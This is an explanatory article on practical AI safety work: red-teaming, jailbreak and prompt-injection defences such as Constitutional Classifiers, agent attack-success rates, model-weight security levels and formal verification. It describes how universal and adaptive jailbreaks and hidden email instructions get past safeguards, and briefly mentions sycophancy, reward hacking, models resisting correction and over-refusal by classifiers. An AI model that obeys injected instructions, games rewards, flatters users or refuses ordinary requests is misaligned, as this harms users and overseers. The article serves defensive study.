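# Practical safety work in AI development and its standing beside capability research

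## What counts as safety work?

Safety work in AI is research, engineering and governance whose main aim is to prevent harm from AI systems. It is done by the companies that build the systems, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes. Capability research is work whose main aim is to help AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. At a company making a chatbot, a team that finds a way for it to solve harder mathematics problems is doing capability research, while a team that trains it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is doing safety work. Many projects are harder to classify, since a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and easier to sell.

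AI ethics studies the harms AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Researchers disagree about whether it is part of AI safety or a separate but related field.

### A chatbot from training to use

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, mostly from the web. Safety work begins with that collection, which can include abusive or illegal material and technical detail useful for weapons. Developers can filter out such text before training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning about those hazards in later training than models whose developers had relied on fixes after the main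 training run.

The developer then has to decide how the chatbot should behave and train it to behave that way. One common method is to have people rate its answers and to reward the model for answers that rate well. But people don't always give the best answers the highest ratings, so a model rewarded for approval can learn to flatter its users and agree with whatever they already think, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

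Testing comes next, either with standard sets of questions or through red-teaming, in which testers attack the system with the developer's permission. Both can miss things, so the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the system's worst behaviour. Casper and Mindermann recount that in April 2025 OpenAI's tests failed to pick up how sycophantic a version of its GPT-4o model had become, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

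At release, the company can open access gradually, as drug makers do in clinical trials, and can add a filter, a second program that checks each answer for dangerous content before the user sees it. Once the chatbot is in use, staff watch for accounts that are trying to misuse it and for users who may be coming to harm. Someone also has to respond when something goes wrong. Anthropic, for instance, reported that in September 2025 it had detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. Much of this depends on the company keeping the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can run a copy without the filter or the account checks.

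Governance is part of all these stages. When a tester finds something alarming, the company may escalate the problem and fix it, or play it down and ship anyway. The outcome depends a good deal on who has the authority to delay a release.

### Where the list of tasks came from

Ten years ago much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought this led to needless speculation, and that researchers could study accidents with the methods they already had. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and they set out five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example:

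- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
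- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written down the wrong goal. Oversight becomes a problem when the goal is right but checking whether the system meets it takes a lot of time or money. Problems with exploration and distributional shift arise during learning, or because of it, even when the goal is right.

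"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was influential partly because it suggested experiments for each problem. To limit side effects, a designer might penalise a robot more the further the room gets from its starting state. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that people in the office make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That also fails in some cases, because doing nothing is not harmless when a robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues left this question and most of the others open.

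By 2021, language models such as GPT-3 had picked up abilities, including arithmetic, that nobody had set out to teach them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list and sorted it under four headings. Robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended on unusual or hostile inputs. Monitoring means detecting misuse and finding out what a model can do, including any hidden behaviour an attacker has planted. Alignment means building models that pursue what people actually value. Systemic safety concerns the setting around the model, such as the security of the computers it runs on and the quality of institutions' decisions about it. *Concrete Problems* had dealt with accidents and largely left out deliberate attackers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the later list as wider, and places the 2016 list mostly under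 alignment and robustness.

The current edition of the Singapore Consensus was published in July 2026, after a meeting that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. It divides safety work into four areas: risk assessment, development, control of systems already running, and societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, software maintainers and everyone else for failures that aren't prevented. The 2025 edition had only the first three. The organisers made resilience a separate area because incidents of misuse and malfunction had kept increasing despite efforts to prevent them.

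The map covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes policy research, so it is narrower than safety work as a whole. Two of its contributors, Casper and Mindermann, write that established methods such as red-teaming and monitoring could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and they want research into why companies failed to apply them.

### What older safety engineering contributes

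Aviation, medicine and nuclear power had to solve versions of these problems long before AI developers did. One method AI developers can borrow from them is hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely and how severe each failure is, and work out what would have to go wrong to cause it. In AI, the result can feed into a safety case, a structured argument with stated assumptions that a system's risk is acceptably low. According to the Singapore Consensus, such techniques are not yet widely used in AI.

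Another contribution is layered protection. Safety engineers often compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, a comparison Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed. Every layer has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If refusal training, an output filter and account monitoring each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are independent, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because an attacker will look for a request that defeats several layers at once.

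The third kind of safety work is incident reporting. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information, because a crash hurts the whole industry. Casper and Mindermann propose that AI companies pool incident reports in the same way.

These industries are an imperfect model. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people after the company took shortcuts to keep pace with competitors. They also doubt that the industries' safety methods would transfer fully to machine learning. Engineers can read conventional software line by line and patch the faulty part, whereas a language model consists of learned numbers that few people can interpret. Practices for electromechanical hardware did not carry over neatly to software, and the researchers expect similar difficulty in moving from software to machine learning.

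### The dispute over scope

On the narrow definition, safety covers misalignment (a system acting on goals its designers did not intend), serious misuse such as help with biological weapons, and loss of human control. The broad definition adds ordinary reliability and everyday harm. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts any work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects. That includes research on a bank's lending model that wrongly turns down Black applicants. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) sorts conference papers by a narrow definition, under which the same research is AI ethics. A paper on keeping an ordinary image classifier accurate when its training labels contain errors would count as safety for ETO and as "reliability" for Silva.

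Silva used the narrow definition to measure the field but strongly objects to it. In Silva's view, adopting it means deciding whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Safety and ethics researchers also mostly work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They attribute the mistrust to complaints on both sides. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, while safety researchers answer that calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

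*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes the fullest case for the broad definition. It argues that tying safety to extinction shuts out researchers who come to the field for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives anyone who doubts the extinction scenario a reason to resist safety measures in general. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that this framing sidelines the safety engineers already at work.

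To show what the field contains, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on November 1, 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, then screened all the papers by hand and kept 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that causes a model to make errors. Other groups covered poor monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control, unsafe exploration, hostile attacks and conditions that change over time. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which includes the papers on existential risk and theoretical work on machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

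This evidence suggests that safety research is mostly about making present systems dependable, but the review's method is biased towards that result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, so a search for it brings in many papers on noisy data, even if the hand screening removed those with no stated safety motive. The databases also leave out most preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) and all of the online forums where people who worry about catastrophe publish much of their work. The review is therefore good evidence that a large body of practical work exists, but weaker evidence of its share of all safety research.

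The same finding can also be used against the broad label. If nearly everything under it concerns noisy data and similar problems, a large total for "safety research" may hide how few people are working on catastrophe, and a funder who sees the total may conclude that the problem is being handled. Published objections to the broad label mostly make other arguments. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* made the political argument in 2024 that the people guarding against bioweapons should not also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of generated images, because the quarrel over the images will damage the work on weapons. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study replied there that safety had always included a mixture of issues and that the attempt to narrow it was new. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has worried that people annoyed by timid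 chatbots will come to think alignment means making AI inoffensive. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, shared that worry but denied that the two kinds of work are separate.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would count as safety work any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and then judge each project on its merits. That seems the better starting point, since a fault like sycophancy can be a nuisance in one conversation and contribute to a death in another. The reply about catastrophe is still a good objection to quoting a single total of safety work. It is a reason to break the total down by kind of harm and to ask which definition the person counting used.

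### How a machine-learning conference works

Counts of this sort usually rely on conference papers, because computer scientists treat the leading conferences much as biologists treat journals. The best-known machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, normally without their names on it. During peer review, several other researchers assess and score the paper, the authors respond, and a more senior researcher weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The leading conferences reject most submissions.

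Papers that pass review enter the main track and appear in the published proceedings. Workshops are smaller meetings on a single subject, usually held alongside the conference but run by their own organisers. Their review is lighter, they accept unfinished work, and many let authors submit the same paper to a main track later. New topics are often first presented there. Researchers in a field can also found their own conference, as those in AI ethics did with FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. By Silva's count, NeurIPS accepted 5,286 main-track papers in 2025, up from 1,898 in 2020, whereas FAccT accepted 206.

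Acceptance matters because universities and company laboratories use it as a shortcut when hiring. They receive more applications than they can read closely, so they look for main-track papers and give workshop papers less weight. Researchers at AI companies can worry less about acceptance, and they publish a good deal of safety work as preprints or blog posts. Doctoral students usually don't have that freedom, so a student with a year of funding left and two possible projects has good reason to choose the one that reviewers already know how to judge.

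## How are models made robust to attack and misuse?

Developers have to defend a chatbot against its own users and against strangers. Some users try to get it to do things its developer trained it to refuse, and an input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the model will read them and act against its user. The defences against the two overlap a good deal, but prompt injection is the harder problem once a model can take actions as well as write.

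### How engineers build a safeguard

Developers start by writing down what the model must not do. A strict reading of a rule against helping with chemical weapons would rule out much of school chemistry, so they also write down what the model should keep answering, such as questions about common medicines.

Refusal training comes next. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The training data also needs harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the model learns to refuse any request that contains a frightening word. Refusal training adds almost no computation to each answer, but it only makes the model more likely to refuse, and the model may still comply with a harmful request unlike any in the training data.

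Some developers add classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. These are separate programs that label text as permitted or forbidden. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. Engineers can retrain a classifier without changing anything else the chatbot does, which makes it easier to fix than the model itself.

Staff, paid outsiders or other AI models red-team the whole system, and engineers take three measurements. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the forbidden result. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Compute overhead is the extra computing that the safeguards use, as a percentage of what the model uses alone. A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the false refusal rate.

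Engineers add the successful attacks to the training data, retrain and start again. Monitoring after release supplies more attacks to learn from.

### Attackers who adapt

This cycle has no natural end, as researchers learned from image classifiers. In 2013 a group led by Christian Szegedy of Google found that it could make a classifier mislabel a photograph with a change too slight for a person to notice. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size has little effect, so an attacker has to search for a change that works.

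The natural remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on such examples. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and θ is the set of learned numbers that make up the classifier. δ is the attacker's change to the image, and ε is the largest change allowed. The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the classifier is. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each image that makes the classifier most wrong. In the outer part, the developer picks the θ that makes the average, written 𝔼, of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

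Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for a strong attack on every image, which makes training take several times as much computation. Accuracy on ordinary images also drops. In tests by Madry's group on a standard set of small photographs, it fell from about 95% to 87%. Under attack, the network trained this way got about 46% right, while a normally trained one got almost everything wrong.

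Many other published defences seemed to work better with fewer resources. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that the ICLR conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. Those seven had made the usual attacks fail without removing the weakness that the attacks exploited. Their developers had tested them against attacks designed for undefended classifiers. A fair test needs an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works and plans around it.

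The same thing happened with language models. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Language may well be harder to defend than images, because the ε in the formula limits what an attacker can do to an image, but nothing comparable limits what a person can type. Developers therefore can't be sure they have searched all the worst cases.

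### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, is one of the most detailed accounts of a layered defence. The defence is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. The main concern was an untrained person trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, who would need a long series of correct answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, all ten would succeed only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a strategy that works on the first question will probably work on the rest.

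The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. A model without refusal training uses the list to write thousands of questions and answers of both kinds. Engineers then create more examples by translating and rewording these, and by having a model imitate known styles of attack. They train an input classifier and an output classifier on the resulting data. As the chatbot writes, the output classifier repeatedly estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new training data.

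To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws), and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions with one strategy. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people actively participated and spent about 4,700 hours on the test, though the total could be as low as 3,200 hours. An answer counted if it contained at least half the harmful detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, and when the team required full detail, none contained more than five.

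Some of the partial successes reflected the grading more than the defence, since long answers could score points without being very useful. One report appeared to answer everything, but the team found that the classifier had correctly flagged the text and a programming error had kept sending it briefly afterwards.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a commercial product. The team then built a second version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and rules that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that this version cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks to 4.4%, from 86% with refusal training alone. It raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. The second version is practical for a company to use, but the human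 testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype.

The original clean record applied only to one prototype and the people who happened to attack it. Anthropic later acknowledged that someone had found a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers. When its researchers tested that design again for a follow-up paper, red-teamers found four attacks that got the model to answer every target question, after an average of 27 hours of work.

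### What the rates mean for a million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day like those in Anthropic's automated test. With refusal training alone, 860 would succeed, and adding the second version of the classifiers would reduce that to 44.

If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, the classifiers stop 816 more of them than refusal training would. They also refuse an extra 0.38% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or about 3,800, which is nearly five for every additional attack stopped. If only 100 of the million requests were attacks, the ratio would be about 47 to one. When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests. That may still be worthwhile when an attack could help someone build a weapon, but it would not be for most lesser harms.

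Both rates are less reliable than the calculations suggest. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so the 0.38% increase amounts to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. People with chemistry questions are also refused more often. The 4.4% doesn't account for attackers learning. Once one of the 44 finds an attack that works, that person can reuse it the next day and tell others.

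The attack success rate also depends a great deal on which attacks are tested, so a company could truthfully report very different rates for much the same kind of model. Sharma's team tested a sample of the prompts its human red-teamers had written, and even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The red-teamers had often changed the questions so much to get them past the classifiers that the answers were no longer useful. The automated set contained only attacks already known to work on a model without safety training. This helps explain why 86% of those attacks still succeeded after refusal training, compared with only 14% in the human sample.

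### When layers fail together

The Swiss cheese arithmetic assumed that layers fail independently. Without that assumption, the share of attacks that gets past two classifiers is the share the first misses multiplied by the share *of those attacks* that the second misses.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, and both are tested on the same 1,000. The first misses 100. If the second misses its usual 10% of those, 10 attacks get past both, or 1% of the total. If the attacks that fool the first tend to be hard for the second as well, it might miss 50 of the 100, and 5% get through. If both miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 get through, and the second classifier adds expense but no protection. Testing either classifier alone would show a 10% miss rate in every case, so developers can learn which case they are in only by testing the two together.

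Sharma and colleagues measured how often attacks in the human sample succeeded after adding each defense. With refusal training alone, about 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

Shared blind spots are likely, because developers often train both classifiers on the same data and build them from similar language models.

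### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, the follow-up paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a gap between the two layers. One classifier had judged the request and the other had judged the answer without seeing the request, so they could miss exchanges that were harmful only when the two were read together. The attacks that used this gap also made the model's answers worse. In one test, a model that normally got 74% on hard science questions got 49% under one attack and 32% under another. This variation worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find an attack that did less damage to the answers.

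The first repair was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, the researchers put a small classifier in front, which checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

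In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal numbers as it writes. The chatbot already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then averages the two scores. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the larger classifier's errors than a second text-reading classifier's did. Pairing the probe with the larger classifier worked better than pairing two text-reading classifiers, even though the probe used far less computation.

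Red-teamers tried to get all of these systems to answer a set of eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious hole is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Serious holes | Red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
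| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and credible, while the gain in robustness is likely but less certain. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty rules between rounds. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak against the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme did find some against the version with a small classifier in front, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

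Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published in 2025. At a million requests a day, that would be 500 refusals instead of 3,800. But when they rebuilt the old pair for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design seems to account for only a small part of the drop. The paper gives no overall attack success rate for the final system, so there is no figure to compare with the 44 successful attacks in the earlier example.

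Industry-wide assessments are less encouraging and indicate that the usual safeguards are well behind the best published defence. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). It also reported progress, since a universal jailbreak now took its testers hours instead of minutes. Casper and Mindermann wrote in July 2026 that models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities were reaching the public with safeguards that people could consistently get around.

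### Why agents are harder to protect

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month's messages to an attacker. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim and can send the same email to a thousand people.

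Defences against jailbreaks help less here. A classifier for weapons questions can look for forbidden content, but forwarding an email is an ordinary action that does harm only because the user didn't ask for it. The developer also can't train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because a coding agent, for example, has to follow the setup notes in its project. The user's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and it has to distinguish which one has authority.

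Some developers therefore put checks at both ends. Anthropic runs probes that inspect what a tool brings back before the model acts on it, and in some products a further classifier blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that it published with that model in September, gives attack success rates with and without these safeguards:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
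|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic also reports results on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had saved from public competitions. Against Anthropic's model, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The comparison is a little imprecise because the other companies' models may have had different safeguards switched on.

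The same model has an attack success rate of 0.1% or 57%, depending on the attacker. The stronger coding attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used to score it, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this far more generous to the attacker than real conditions, and it probably is, because a real attacker seldom knows the exact setting and risks discovery with every try. Still, the fixed set repeats the mistake of the early image defences by testing a new system against attacks designed for older ones, a problem with fixed sets that Anthropic also points out. Even with the safeguards on, the stronger attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

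Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can automate them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older model, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 99%. The shortfall suggests that some tasks resist almost every attack while others fail quickly, so a company can't use the average to identify which of its own tasks are vulnerable.

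One safeguard can also undo another, as happened with Fable 5.1. When a classifier flags a request as possible misuse for hacking, it sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, including all those that led to successful attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, though these may have been easier because the classifier had already removed the suspicious ones. Even so, a measure meant to stop users from misusing the model had exposed them to attacks by other people. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

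Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later. The model roughly matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the report, but in one respect it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that users paste in themselves. That would make sense, because pasted text arrives inside the user's message and appears to have the user's authority.

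Other companies publish less. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in only one setting and only with known attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and noted that OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved. Both can be true. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2% could still produce no successes, and real attackers don't pick their attacks at random. Without stronger evidence, a company that gives an agent access to its email should assume that an injection will occasionally work, and should limit what the agent can send, and to whom, without a person's approval.

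## How are models released and run securely?

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without classifiers or account checks and can train away its refusals, so secure release starts with protecting the weights. The developer then has to decide who may use the model, limit what it can access, monitor how people use it and respond when something goes wrong.

### Protecting the weights

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the right computers could run such a model for less than a cent per thousand words.

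RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to get at the weights. Some exploit bugs or stolen passwords, while others involve bribing an employee or breaking into a building. One needs only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of whatever it plugs into. The report then set out five security levels, each defined by the attacker that it should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
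|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
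| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, and the gaps between them are large. A company at level 2 has no planned defence against its own staff, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

The limit on outgoing data works by making the weights slow to copy, because they are so large. If they fill two terabytes and a device lets out only one megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days. The same connection could still carry more than 150,000 words of ordinary answers every second. Some of RAND's experts called the limit very useful, while others called it both ineffective and damaging to legitimate use. The limit also depends on someone noticing the leak, and RAND reports that most advanced attackers stay inside a network for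 years before anyone discovers them.

Extra layers of security help only if an attacker has to get past them. An attacker can avoid all the protection around one copy of a model by stealing a forgotten second copy from a less secure server, and better software won't stop a bribed engineer. RAND therefore advises companies to get basic protections working everywhere before they spend heavily on the next level of security.

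In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The experts it consulted disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since appeared.

The most specific ratings from 2026 come from leaks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, recounts a Financial Times report of December 4 in which two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same report as putting both companies below level 3. The difference matters because Faisal describes level 3 as enough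 to keep out criminals, while a company just below it may not reliably keep out criminals or a disgruntled employee.

Companies say less on the record. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls model weights a valuable target for well-resourced states and proposes that frontier developers defend against threats from inside and outside. It doesn't give a RAND level for Anthropic. Under the proposal, developers would publish only an outline of their security and share details with a government agency on request. That is reasonable, since the details would help attackers, but the public would have to trust either the company or the agency.

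Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should take responsibility for these companies' security instead of leaving it to private business decisions. RAND's findings partly support this, because level 5 would probably require help from the national security community. Level 5 measures are also burdensome for a company with competitors. For example, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

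Even perfect protection for a model's weights would not protect the knowledge of how to make them, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scheme to that knowledge.

### Proving that software lacks certain bugs

Many break-ins begin with a bug in ordinary software, such as one that makes a document reader run commands hidden in a file. The usual way to look for such bugs is fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of odd inputs and waiting for it to crash. But even a ten-byte input has about a trillion trillion possible values, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

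Formal verification covers every possible input at once. An engineer states a property, such as "no input makes this program write outside its own memory", and writes a mathematical proof of it that a computer can check. The difficulty has always been the amount of work. The best-known example, an operating system core called seL4, has only about 8,700 lines of code, but verifying it took experts years. Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, reported the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's argument that AI would bring the method into everyday use.

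Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are software that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team converted the libraries' existing fuzzing tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the compiled test programs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Software checks them, so people need to read only the statements that the proofs establish.

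Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, which is useful even to someone who doubts the proofs. One bug in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, could make a program write past the end of the memory allocated for its data.

The proofs are strong evidence, but they cover only memory errors in particular test programs compiled for a chip design called RISC-V. A function that the tests never call may still contain a bug, and the compiler produces different code for an ordinary laptop. A program without memory errors can still give wrong answers or show a file to the wrong person.

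*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a language model writes both the statement and the proof. Researchers gave one such system a deliberately false claim: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45. The system translated the claim into formal language but added that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another test, models' formal descriptions of real software were almost always grammatical but matched the code only about 46% of the time.

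Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in saying that experts are needed, but the examples support them. Anthropic's project avoids much of the problem by starting from existing tests and proving things about the compiled code. The problem would return for a property like "only the account holder can read this file", which somebody has to define correctly first. For a company guarding its weights, verified software blocks only some of the 38 routes to stealing them.

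### Deciding who gets access

A cautious developer releases a strong model in stages. Staff use it first, then a small group of outside testers, then selected customers, and finally the public. Each stage reveals problems that a smaller group would have missed, and the developer can fix them before more people are exposed. Withdrawing the model gets harder as customers come to depend on it.

A developer can limit access to the most dangerous abilities to selected customers. Applicants typically have to show who they are, where they work and why they need the model. Biology is an obvious candidate, since the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also help someone design a dangerous virus. Classifiers handle this overlap badly and refuse some legitimate requests, but the developer can relax them for vetted researchers.

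Identity checks also have drawbacks. Vetted accounts have fewer restrictions, which makes them worth stealing. The checks favour people at well-known institutions over, say, an independent programmer who maintains important free software. Approved applicants can still misuse the model, so the developer has to keep monitoring their accounts.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of restricted access to a model with hacking abilities. Anthropic says the model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such findings are useful to both defenders and attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the model to security researchers, as Willison noted at the time, which gave defenders a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool.

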